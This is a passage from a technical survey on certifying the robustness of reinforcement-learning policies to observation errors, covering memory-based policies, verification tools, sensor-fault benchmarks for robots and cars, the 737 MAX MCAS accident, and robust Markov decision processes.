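and that the agent switches to a different action when m reaches 0.5. The correct reading is 0 at every step and the memory starts at 0, so the clean memory stays at 0. The adversary can change each reading by up to 0.1.

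With clean memory, the action stays the same for any reading error below 0.5, five times the adversary's limit, so every one-step check passes. But if the adversary shows 0.1 at every step, the memory becomes 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after n steps 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The memory reaches 0.469 after six steps and 0.522 after seven, so the action flips at the seventh step. The memory error keeps growing towards 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, ten times the error of one step.

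During the first six steps, the true state and every action match those of the clean run, so an observer watching the car would see nothing wrong.

How much error builds up depends on how much of the old memory the policy keeps at each step.

| Share of memory kept | Limit of the memory error | Action flips at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | none | 5 |

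The original policy keeps 0.9 of its memory at each step, and an attack can never flip its action if the error at each step is at most 0.05. The certified radius for a single step is 0.5, which is ten times too large to guarantee the whole episode.

Checking the action while the agent runs doesn't solve the problem. For a memoryless policy, if the action is constant over the ball around every reading, the attack has had no effect. But an agent with memory can only run this check with the memory it has, which may already be wrong. Suppose the correct reading has been −0.2 for a long time, so the clean memory is −2, but the adversary has been showing −0.1, so the actual memory is −1. The correct reading then jumps to 1.8. The clean memory would become 0, below the threshold. The agent sees 1.9 instead, and its memory becomes 1.0, above the threshold. No reading within 0.1 of the one shown would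 have changed the action at any step, so every check passes, yet the last action is wrong.

### Stacked frames

A frame stack holds only the last k frames, which makes it easier to certify. Still, one corrupted frame appears in k successive inputs, so it can affect k decisions.

In Kumar and colleagues' threat model, the adversary can alter each frame once, when it first arrives, and the altered frame stays in the stack until it drops out. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker may control what the agent observes without being able to rewrite its stored frames. Their agents for cartpole and for Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, use five frames.

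If the adversary can change every frame by up to ε, the total change to an input of k frames can exceed ε, depending on the norm. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general formula for an ℓp norm, k^(1/p)·ε. The total can therefore reach ε√k in the ℓ2 norm, but it stays within ε in the ℓ∞ norm.

A stack of four frames therefore needs an ℓ2 radius of 2ε. If smoothing gives such a policy a radius of 0.64 on the whole stack, that radius covers an error of only 0.32 per frame. A transformer that reads the last 100 observations needs a radius of 10ε.

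A certificate that covers errors only in the newest frame can miss serious failures. Suppose a policy estimates the closing speed from two radar readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with an error of up to half a metre. An error in the newest reading alone can change the estimated speed by up to 5 m/s, while opposite errors in both readings can change it by up to 10 m/s. A constant error, which was the worst case for the leaky memory, does not affect this estimate because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other.

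The induction works again if the certificate at each step covers every combination of errors in the stack. As long as the true states have matched so far, each frame in the stack differs from its clean version by at most ε, so the certificate applies.

### Certifying the whole history

The same argument works for a recurrent policy if the certificate at step t covers every sequence of allowed errors from the start of the episode up to t. A 200-step episode therefore requires 200 certificates, and the last must cover errors in all 200 observations.

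Methods for recurrent classifiers can provide these certificates, because choosing an action from a finite list after t observations is the same kind of problem as classifying a sequence of length t. The equivalence ends at the first step where an action can change, because an action can affect later observations, while a classifier's output has no effect on the rest of a recording.

One way to verify a policy with memory is unrolling, which Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues applied to recurrent agents in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). It makes one copy of the network for each time step and connects each copy's memory to the next, producing an ordinary network that existing tools can verify. But Jacoby, Barrett and Katz point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) that the network grows with the number of steps,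 which makes long sequences infeasible to verify.

Hosseini and colleagues compared unrolling with two later methods on a simulated moon lander, asking whether its tilt is below 6° after a given number of steps. Both later methods turn the problem into an exactly equivalent mixed-integer linear program, in which each ReLU becomes a yes-or-no choice. The newer one first uses fast bounds to settle as many of these choices as it can. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 10,000.

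| Steps | Unrolling | Direct encoding (2023) | Encoding with fast bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 6 | timed out | 93 | 73 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 | 396 |

At ten steps, the newest method is about 3.5 times as fast as the 2023 one. The paper reports an order-of-magnitude speedup for longer horizons. Ten steps also cover only a small part of a landing. In these tests, the wind and starting state are uncertain, but the observations are exact. The framework could include sensor errors by having the environment set a new error at each step, but this would add more variables to an already slow calculation.

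Fast bounds alone are cheap, but they can become very loose when a memory carries them forward. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0:

z′ = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) + z).

The first difference is never larger than the sum subtracted from it, so z stays at 0. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately and allow z to rise by 1 at every step, so after 100 steps the bound on z is 100.

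POPQORN uses tighter bounds. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and works backwards from the output to every input frame. Ko and colleagues tested it on networks that read an image of a handwritten digit in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. For a basic recurrent network with 32 units, the average results in ℓ2 error per frame were:

| Frames | Certified error | Error needed by an attack | Ratio |
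|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.203 | 1.377 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 0.105 | 1.030 | 9.9 |
| 14 | 0.049 | 0.758 | 15.4 |

As the sequences get longer, the certified error falls much faster than the error an attack needs. When both are converted into totals with the factor √k, the certified error falls from 0.41 to 0.18, while the attack's error stays between 2.7 and 2.9 if every frame uses its maximum. This suggests that the longer sequences mainly loosened the bounds rather than making the networks more fragile, although a stronger attack might have needed less error.

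They also certified errors in one frame at a time for a network that recognises digits from pen movements. The certified radius tended to be larger for errors late in the sequence than for errors near the start. Each input gives the pen's position relative to the previous point, so an early error displaces everything drawn afterwards, whereas in the leaky memory the oldest errors matter least.

POPQORN took about four hours on 16 graphics processors to certify 1,000 four-frame sequences for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Certifying the same number of 14-frame sequences took a day, or roughly 86 seconds each, which is far too slow for an agent to do at every step.

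Certifying LSTMs takes a lot of computation because their gates multiply two changing quantities. POPQORN uses gradient search to find planes that bound each product from above and below. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) criticise this search as slow and not guaranteed to find the best planes. Their verifier, PROVER, samples points on the product's surface, fits a plane to them by linear programming and shifts the plane until it is a valid bound everywhere.

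PROVER then combines several valid planes to suit the property being proved. In a small example, the difference between two outputs had to be positive. The individually tightest planes gave a lower bound of only −0.11, but the combined planes proved that the difference was positive. Ryou and colleagues used this method to certify speech classifiers, for which they found POPQORN too slow.

### Invariants on the memory

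A bound on the memory that holds at every step makes it unnecessary to copy the network. For the leaky memory, one such bound is |m| ≤ 1. It holds at the start, and if it holds before an update, it also holds afterwards, because |m| can then be at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. The proof checks only one update but covers episodes of any length.

Jacoby and colleagues automate the search for such invariants in basic recurrent networks:

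1. Propose a lower and an upper bound for each memory unit, each a constant multiplied by the number of updates so far.
2. Check that if the bounds hold at one step, they hold at the next. If they don't, propose looser ones.
3. Replace the memory units with ordinary inputs that can take any value within the bounds, and try to prove the property. If this fails, propose tighter bounds and go back to step 2.

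Both checks need only one copy of the network. On a small network, the tool proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

They then tested six larger networks that identify speakers, each with about 220 neurons, on sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries, or 67%, and could not settle the rest. Each query covered only whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the first, so a proof doesn't rule out the network wrongly choosing some other speaker.

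The success rate fell as sequences grew longer, because the bounds grow in proportion to time while the memory values usually don't. For the leaky memory, a straight-line bound starting at 0 has to rise by 0.1 per step to cover the first update, so it allows a value of 18 after 180 steps, although the memory can never exceed 1.

An invariant can cover the true state and the policy's memory together. Hosseini and colleagues look for a set of state and memory pairs that contains every possible starting pair and that the closed loop never leaves. With sensor errors included, this would be a robust invariant set with the memory as extra coordinates. They prove that no algorithm can settle every question about unlimited time, but for a cartpole policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved in at most 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced forever. For a policy with a single layer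 of 32 units, their proof attempts timed out for two of the four angle limits they tried. These proofs assume exact observations and a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

### Memories that forget

An engineer can also design the memory so that errors fade. Suppose that, for the same observation, the update brings any two memories closer by at least a factor λ < 1, and that an observation error of ε moves the new memory by at most Kε. As with the drift bound, the memory error then never exceeds

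r = Kε/(1 − λ).

The induction works again if, at every step of the clean run, the policy takes the same action for every memory within r of the clean one. The true states stay equal because the actions are the same, and the memory error stays below r because old errors fade. For the leaky memory, K = 1 and λ = 0.9. A per-step error of 0.1 gives r = 1.0, so the check correctly fails. A per-step error of 0.04 gives r = 0.4, and the action can never flip.

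This requires only a slightly larger check at each step, but the policy also loses information it should keep. To keep half of an observation's effect after 200 steps, the leaky memory would need λ = 0.9965, and the memory error could then reach 289 times the error of one reading.

A memory with only a few possible values can avoid this trade-off. If it stores only whether the car has passed a certain road sign, a small error usually leaves the stored value unchanged. A certificate can then prove that both the action and the memory stay the same, which is enough for the original induction. The proof fails when a reading is so close to the boundary that an allowed error would change what the agent stores.

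An LSTM has a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each memory cell, that works like the 0.9 in the leaky memory. But the network computes this number from the current observation and its own previous output, so a false reading can also change how much it forgets. If a cell holds 10 and the gate moves from 0.90 to 0.92, the cell changes by 0.2 in that step. A gate below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that errors fade.

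If none of these methods is practical, one can certify a policy's expected return instead of its individual actions. Kumar and colleagues bound this return for a smoothed policy without assuming anything about the policy's form, so their guarantee also covers recurrent networks and transformers.

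## Which sensor faults lie outside the certified set?

Every certificate so far assumes that the observation error stays inside the ball B(s). Sensors can also freeze, go blank or deliver readings late, and these faults can cause errors far larger than the certified balls allow.

### How large the errors are

Let oₜ be the correct reading at step t and ôₜ the reading the agent receives. For distances, we use half a metre as a practical radius. For 84 × 84 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, we use either an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, as in the action certification rates, or an ℓ2 radius of 2. Only the best Freeway agents of Wu and colleagues had certified ℓ2 radii above 2.

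| Fault | Reading received | Example | Size of the error | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | ôₜ = oₜ + b | A radar adds 0.3 m | 0.3 m | Yes, if b is within the radius |
| Miscalibration | ôₜ = c·oₜ + b | The scale is 5% too long at 40 m | 2 m | Only for short distances |
| Dropout | ôₜ = 0 | A gap of 40 m reads as 0 | 40 m | No |
| Freezing | ôₜ = oₖ for all t > k | A position freezes for 0.5 s at 20 m/s | 10 m | Only briefly or at low speed |
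| Delay | ôₜ = oₜ₋d | A position arrives 0.1 s late at 20 m/s | 2 m | Only at low speed |
| Reordered frames | ôₜ = oⱼ, with j out of order | Two positions 0.1 s apart swap places at 20 m/s | 2 m each | Only at low speed |
| Occlusion | ô = c wherever something covers the lens | 8 × 8 black pixels turn white | ℓ∞ 1, ℓ2 8 | No |
| Lighting | ô = α·o + β | Every pixel brightens by 0.1 | ℓ∞ 0.1, ℓ2 8.4 | No |
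| Fog | ô = (1 − f)·o + f | 20% white haze over a black image | ℓ∞ 0.2, ℓ2 16.8 | No |
| Tilted camera | ô(i, j) = o(i, j − 1) | A sharp edge down the whole image moves by one pixel | ℓ∞ 1, ℓ2 9.2 | No |

When a sensor freezes or lags, its error depends on how fast things move. A frozen radar on a parked car reads correctly, but at 20 m/s a frozen position reading leaves the half-metre ball after 25 milliseconds.

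If the software replaces a lost frame with the previous one, the fault is a short freeze, and if it fills in zeros, the fault is a dropout. Reordering does the most harm to policies that calculate speeds. Suppose the gap to a lorry shrinks from 40 to 38 metres in 0.1 seconds. If the two readings are swapped, the agent calculates that the gap is growing at 20 m/s when it is shrinking at that rate.

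For images, which faults lie outside the certified set depends on the norm. A dead pixel, one of the faults in the real-robot tests of *RobustVLA* (2025), can have an error of 1 in both norms, which is far outside the ℓ∞ ball but inside the ℓ2 ball. Faults that affect the whole image have larger errors in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. On an 84 × 84 image, an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.024, about six grey levels, or half that if the agent stacks four frames. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) simulates a camera in poor light with noise of standard deviation 0.20 per pixel, which typically has an ℓ2 size of about 17 on an image of the same size.

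Only experiments can show how much harm an error outside the ball does.

### Certified training and natural image changes

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested whether training against norm-ball attacks also protects Atari agents from ordinary changes to the image. She compared standard Q-networks with agents trained by RADIAL or SA-DDQN, a version of the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Her measure, the impact, is 0 if the score doesn't change and 1 if it falls to the lowest the game allows. Each result is an average over ten runs.

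| Change to the image | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation of 1.4° or 3° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

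These changes are hard for a person to see, yet nearly all of them ruined every agent's performance. The changes lie far outside the certified balls, so these failures don't contradict any certificate. On BankHeist, for example, the brightness setting turns a black pixel into one of 40 grey levels.

Korkmaz goes further and concludes that the robustly trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. The table doesn't show this, since almost every entry is close to 1 and the one large difference, for blur, favours SA-DDQN. Her better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made the robustly trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one's. If these numbers are grey levels, as her other settings suggest, the collapse starts just beyond a budget of 3/255. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports that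 RADIAL agents still earn high rewards under attack at that budget.

Her explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, while a brightness change affects the whole image, so training against such perturbations can leave an agent more sensitive to brightness changes. The blur result fits this, because an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail loses little when blur removes it. But she tested only a few games, which doesn't establish how general the trade-off is.

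### Robots and cars with faulty sensors

Recent benchmarks test much larger policies called vision-language-action models (VLAs). These neural networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output a robot's movements. Most of the tests use simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. None of these models has a certificate, so the results show which faults matter but not whether certificates hold.

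*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested three VLAs and three related models that also predict future images. Each robot has one scene camera and one wrist camera. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No fault | 92.5–98.8% |
| Mask over the object to pick up | 81.0–93.4% |
| Brief blackouts or noise | 67.9–86.0% |
| Mask over the gripper or a point of contact | 16.2–71.6% |
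| One camera delayed, frozen or replaying old images | 16.6–34.5% |
| One camera missing | 10.1–29.3% |

The size of the pixel error poorly predicts the damage. Stale images accurately show the scene a moment earlier, but they did far more harm than hiding the object. High success with a hidden object doesn't necessarily show robustness either. When a different object stood in the target's usual place, success fell to between 4% and 22%, which suggests that the models partly rely on memorized positions.

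In trials on a real arm, delaying the scene camera by one planning cycle cut one VLA's success rate on a pick-and-place task from 100% to 20%. On a shorter task that only required moving an object, the rate stayed at 100%. With ten trials per condition, a contrast this large is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on 22 kinds of fault at three strengths, with 13,200 faulty episodes per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The worst fault was covering 10% to 40% of the image, which left the models with an average of only a third of their normal success. Hiding the object had a small effect, but a randomly placed patch can also cover the gripper, which may explain the difference.

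A model's success at one fault strength doesn't reliably predict its success at the next. When Chen and colleagues widened a motion blur from 5 to 9 to 15 pixels, the model OpenVLA-OFT kept 60%, 29% and 2% of its normal success, while another, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% throughout. *StableVLA* (2026) reports a steeper drop on one group of tasks, where success under random pixel noise fell from 50.2% to 0.6% between neighbouring levels.

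Benchmarks give different results for errors in the robot's reported position. In Chen and colleagues' tests, noise of 1 to 5 cm and 5° to 15° in the reported pose of the hand cut the models' success to 39% of its normal rate. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise of 0.2 to 5 cm and 0.5° to 8°. At the middle noise level, success was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without noise. They suggest that the models locate the arm by camera rather than from the reported pose. When they added the same noise to the arm's controller, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96% to 47% at 2 cm.

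OpenVLA-OFT kept only 7% of its normal success when Chen and colleagues replaced all its reported positions with zeros, but completely corrupting the reported pose did no harm in Cui and colleagues' test. The noise in the two benchmarks may enter at different points, but that would not explain this difference. Running both versions of each fault on the same copy of the model would help explain the conflicting results. For now, "robust to position noise" means little unless the claim also describes how the noise enters the system.

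Driving tests also show that the effect depends on the setting. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that a change of contrast left the success rate at 90% in the Udacity environment but 52% in Donkey Car. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that blank camera images raised a driving planner's average position error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. This test compares plans with recorded drives. The errors could grow in a closed loop, where the planner would have to continue from the position its own mistake led to.

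### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its MCAS software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy, but the crash shows that a persistent sensor fault can be catastrophic in a closed loop.

MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle was high enough to risk a stall, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to lower the nose. According to Keneally (2019), the official Indonesian report found that the left sensor, which a maintenance crew had fitted the day before, had an undetected bias of 21°. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that the same fault had activated MCAS on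 the previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit seems to have been crucial in helping the crew.

MCAS had a limit on its output, but the limit applied to each activation separately. Boeing increased it from 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, according to AVweb, to 2.5 degrees, according to the report quoted in Bellamy (2019). The pilots could interrupt MCAS by adjusting the stabilizer themselves, but the sensor reading remained too high, so MCAS activated again. Like an action-deviation certificate, the limit bounded each command but not the sum of the commands.

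A ball with a radius of 21° would not have helped. Airliners normally fly at angles of attack well below 21°, so the same reading could come from an aircraft in normal flight or one about to stall, and MCAS would have to respond to both in the same way. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed. The software could not have identified the faulty one, but it could have switched MCAS off.

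The fault was one of several causes. According to AVweb, the investigation also found problems with the aircraft's design, pilot training and maintenance.

### Why a larger ball is a poor remedy

Certifying a larger ball would cover more of these faults, but it would also create more states that cannot be certified. Any policy that changes its action somewhere has some such states.

Suppose a car brakes once the gap to the lorry reads less than 40 metres. An error of ε can change the action when the gap is within ε of 40 metres, so no action-invariance certificate can hold there. If ε is half a metre, this uncertified band is one metre wide. A car that closes at 20 m/s and decides ten times a second moves two metres between decisions, so in half of all approaches it makes no decision inside the band. If ε is 10 metres, large enough to cover the frozen position, the band is 20 metres wide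 and every approach contains about ten uncertified decisions, so the induction always fails.

If an agent that acts on images has certificates with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, it must take the same action in every state certified at that radius. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, the image halfway between any two others differs from each by at most 0.5 at every pixel. Certificates at both images therefore cover the halfway image, so the agent's action there must equal its action at each of them. Covering a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge would require a radius of 1.

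The larger ball also contains errors that no sensor produces. A lighting fault of size 0.1 makes the whole image lighter or darker, but the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains every pattern in which each pixel independently becomes lighter or darker by 0.1. Only two of these 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ patterns are uniform changes of brightness. The certificate has to hold for all the others as well, including those an attacker would choose.

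Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that when a single ℓ2 budget covers the whole episode, the return that existing methods can guarantee rapidly drops to zero as the certified radius grows. A constant brightness error of 0.1 uses up a budget of 8.4 × √200, or about 119, in 200 steps. Adding more noise to a smoothed policy does not solve this problem. Wu and colleagues point out that too much noise shrinks the gap between the values of the two best actions, which reduces the radius again.

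### Certifying a family of faults

An engineer can instead certify only the errors that a particular fault can cause. If a function T(o, θ) describes how the fault changes a correct reading o, with a few parameters θ for its strength, the certificate has to prove that

π(T(o, θ)) = π(o) for every θ in a stated range.

For a change of brightness, T(o, β) adds β to every pixel. Suppose an agent turns left if one pixel is brighter than another, and the two have values 0.6 and 0.5. In the ℓ∞ ball, the first pixel can darken while the second brightens, so the certified radius is only 0.05. A uniform change preserves their order as long as neither reaches the limit of 0 or 1. The agent is therefore robust to uniform lighting changes much larger than its certified radius.

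Existing tools can certify such a family by covering it with small balls. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 around a brightened image covers a range of 2/255 in β, so 26 balls cover every change from −0.1 to 0.1. If all 26 certificates prove that the agent takes the same action as on the correct image, no brightness change in that range can alter the action. Whole-pixel shifts are even simpler to check, because shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give only 25 images and the engineer can run the network on every one.

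The number of balls grows quickly with the number of parameters. If contrast can also change each pixel by up to 0.1, the two errors must share the radius of 1/255, and a simple grid needs 51 values of each parameter, or 2,601 balls. Four such parameters would need about 108 million. Bound propagation can avoid the grid by treating the parameters as the network's inputs and the fault as its first layer, though its bounds may then be loose. Oikarinen and colleagues say RADIAL could be similarly extended to cover rotations and changes of colour or brightness, but their experiments cover only norm balls.

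*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the idea to a simulated car. It verifies the controller for brightness changes of up to 0.2 and motion blur of one to six pixels. The verification works on a compressed representation learned from example images, so its result depends on the quality of that representation. A learned model of the fault can also help in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes traffic-sign classifiers trained with a learned model of how night images change into day images. They were 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary classifiers, which scored around 50%, but this improvement was measured in tests rather than certified.

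A certificate for one family of faults gives no protection against faults outside it. Training for robustness shows the same limit. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on images from moved cameras and other visual changes. The extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when they moved the scene camera. But when they rotated the arm's commands, as a wrong camera-to-arm calibration would, success was about the same with the extra training (66.3%) as without it (67.3%).

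No one can list every sensor fault. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) lists ten kinds of sensor failure based on established classifications, but acknowledges that the list cannot be exhaustive. Its tests also corrupt only one sensor at a time, whereas heavy rain could affect a car's camera and laser scanner together.

For delays, even a correct family isn't enough if the certificate requires an unchanged action. If a one-step delay never changes a memoryless policy's action at any step of the clean run, then π(oₜ₋₁) = π(oₜ) throughout. Only an agent that repeats its first action for the whole episode can meet this condition at every step.

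A safe-action certificate can tolerate the delay. On the dry road, the car needs 33 metres to slow down behind the lorry. If its readings arrive up to 0.1 seconds late at 20 m/s, the true gap is up to two metres shorter than the reading, so the car can allow for the delay by braking two metres earlier. A frozen reading also needs a monitor, because its error keeps growing. If the monitor detects the freeze within 0.2 seconds and then makes the car brake, the error before braking is at most four metres, and the car can allow for that too.

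## Does robustness to false observations protect against changed dynamics?

A car with perfect sensors can still crash if the road is icier than its policy allows for. The agent then perceives the state correctly, but its actions have different effects. A heavier load, worn brakes or other drivers who change their behaviour can cause the same problem.

### Two worst-case problems

For a policy π that reacts only to the current observation, both problems ask how low an adversary can push the expected return. If the adversary falsifies observations, the problem is to

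minimise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] over ν, where ν(s) ∈ B(s), aₜ = π(ν(sₜ)) and sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

Here ν(s) is the observation shown in state s, P is the transition kernel, and ~ means "drawn from". If the dynamics change instead, the problem is to

minimise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] over P′ ∈ 𝒫, where aₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ P′(· | sₜ, aₜ).

𝒫 is the set of kernels considered possible. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* also distinguishes changes to the observation function from changes to the transition function.

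An adversary that falsifies observations acts before the agent decides, while one that changes the dynamics acts afterwards. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes from this difference that a policy whose actions vary smoothly with the state is not guaranteed to be robust to changed dynamics.

### Observation attacks as restricted changes of the dynamics

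Suppose the adversary shows ŝ in state s. A deterministic policy takes the action π(ŝ), and the next state comes from P(· | s, π(ŝ)). Someone who knew nothing of the attack could explain the same result differently, by assuming that the agent took its usual action π(s) and that the dynamics had changed. For a fixed policy, the two explanations give every trajectory the same probability. An observation attack is therefore equivalent to a change of dynamics in which the next-state distribution at s comes from the set

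K(s) = {P(· | s, π(ŝ)) : ŝ ∈ B(s)}.

A reward that depends on the action has to change in the same way. For a random policy, each member of K(s) is a mixture of the distributions for several actions.

To evaluate a policy under the strongest observation attack, Zhang and colleagues use an equation that takes a minimum over B(s) at each state. A worst-case evaluation under uncertain dynamics similarly takes a minimum over possible next-state distributions.

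A guarantee that allows any choice from K(s) at every state thus also covers the observation attack. A guarantee against the observation attack does not cover all changes in dynamics, because K(s) contains only the distributions produced by the actions the policy would take within the ball. If an action-invariance certificate holds at s, K(s) contains only the unperturbed distribution P(· | s, π(s)). The certificate then ensures that false observations within the ball cannot change the transition distribution at s, but it does not protect against changes in the environment itself.

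The equivalence also doesn't extend to the search for the best policy, because K(s) changes with the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that under observation attacks, a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no memoryless policy is best in all states. In the standard model of uncertain dynamics, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### The same action on a slippery road

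A car that brakes fully from speed v on a level road with friction coefficient μ stops after v²/(2μg) metres, where g is 9.81 m/s². From 20 m/s, it stops after 29 metres when μ is 0.7 and after 102 metres when μ is 0.2.

Suppose a policy brakes fully whenever the sensor reads an obstacle's distance as 45 metres or less, and an obstacle suddenly appears 40 metres ahead. The true gap never exceeds 40 metres after that, so an action-invariance certificate with a radius of 5 metres holds at every step. At a friction of 0.7, the car stops with 11 metres to spare, even if an adversary changes each reading by up to 5 metres. At a friction of 0.2, the car hits the obstacle at 15.6 m/s even though the readings are perfect and the certificate still holds at every step.

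Braking alone can't prevent this crash once the obstacle appears. To stop within 40 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car must already be travelling at 12.5 m/s or less. To be robust to ice here, the car has to drive more slowly beforehand, and no check on the stability of the braking action would show that.

Full braking on ice slows the car only as much as gentler braking would on a dry road. The ice therefore leads to states that the car could have reached on the dry road, but through a different action from the one the certificate guarantees. Other changes lead to states that no action could have reached. For example, a gust can push the car sideways without turning it, which no combination of steering and braking does.

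Robustness to changed dynamics also gives only partial protection against false observations. Suppose a proof shows that the car stops in time at any friction between 0.2 and 0.7, even if the friction changes from step to step. The proof also covers false readings that weaken the braking on a dry road to no less than two sevenths of full force, since the effect on the car is the same. It doesn't cover a false reading that makes the car accelerate.

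### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a known transition kernel. In a robust Markov decision process, the kernel is only known to lie in some set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory at about the same time, and both journal versions appeared in 2005. Both papers address estimation error, since engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data and the best policy can be very sensitive to mistakes in them.

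Both papers assign each state s and action a a set P(s, a) of possible next-state distributions. One way to build it is to include every distribution p close enough to the observed frequencies p̂:

Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) ≤ c/(2n).

Here n is the number of observations, and c, which comes from a standard statistical table, is 3.84 for two possible outcomes and 95% confidence. If the driver ahead braked in 10 of 100 recorded situations, the set contains every braking probability from about 5% to 16%. With 100 in 1,000, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%.

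The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case, which satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p ∈ P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

An imagined adversary called nature picks the most harmful distribution for each action, and the agent picks the action that does best against it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates this model to games in which both players have perfect information. An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

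Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", because finding the worst-case transition probabilities adds only a logarithmic factor. In Iyengar's tests, however, the robust calculation took about 9 seconds instead of 5 with 500 states, and 650 instead of 136 with 2,000 states. He had not optimised the code, so these ratios may overstate the extra time needed.

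Iyengar also tested robust policies on random problems in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policies performed about 15% worse than the ordinary policy under the estimated probabilities, but more than 2.5 times as well in the worst case. He suggests that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states.

As with randomized smoothing, the 95% applies to each set separately, so a formal guarantee for a whole episode needs much higher confidence in each set. The bound on the return can still be correct even when some sets are wrong.

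### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation depends on rectangularity, the assumption that nature's choice at one state and action never limits its choices elsewhere or later. The return is the current reward plus discounted future rewards, and nature's later choices affect only the future rewards. If those choices are independent of the current one, an algorithm can compute the worst-case return from each next state s′, store it as a single number V(s′), and use these numbers to find the most harmful current distribution. If the choices are linked, the most harmful distribution now may rule out the most harmful one later. The worst-case return from s′ then depends on what nature has already chosen, so one number per state isn't enough.

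Iyengar gives an example where the rectangularity assumption is wrong. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 1/3, whatever the proportion. Under rectangularity, the proportion can change after the announcement. In the worst case, all 60 balls are green before the announcement, so the probability of "not green" is 1/3. If the announcement is "not green", all 60 are then blue, so the probability of red is again 1/3. The robust value of the bet is therefore 1/9.

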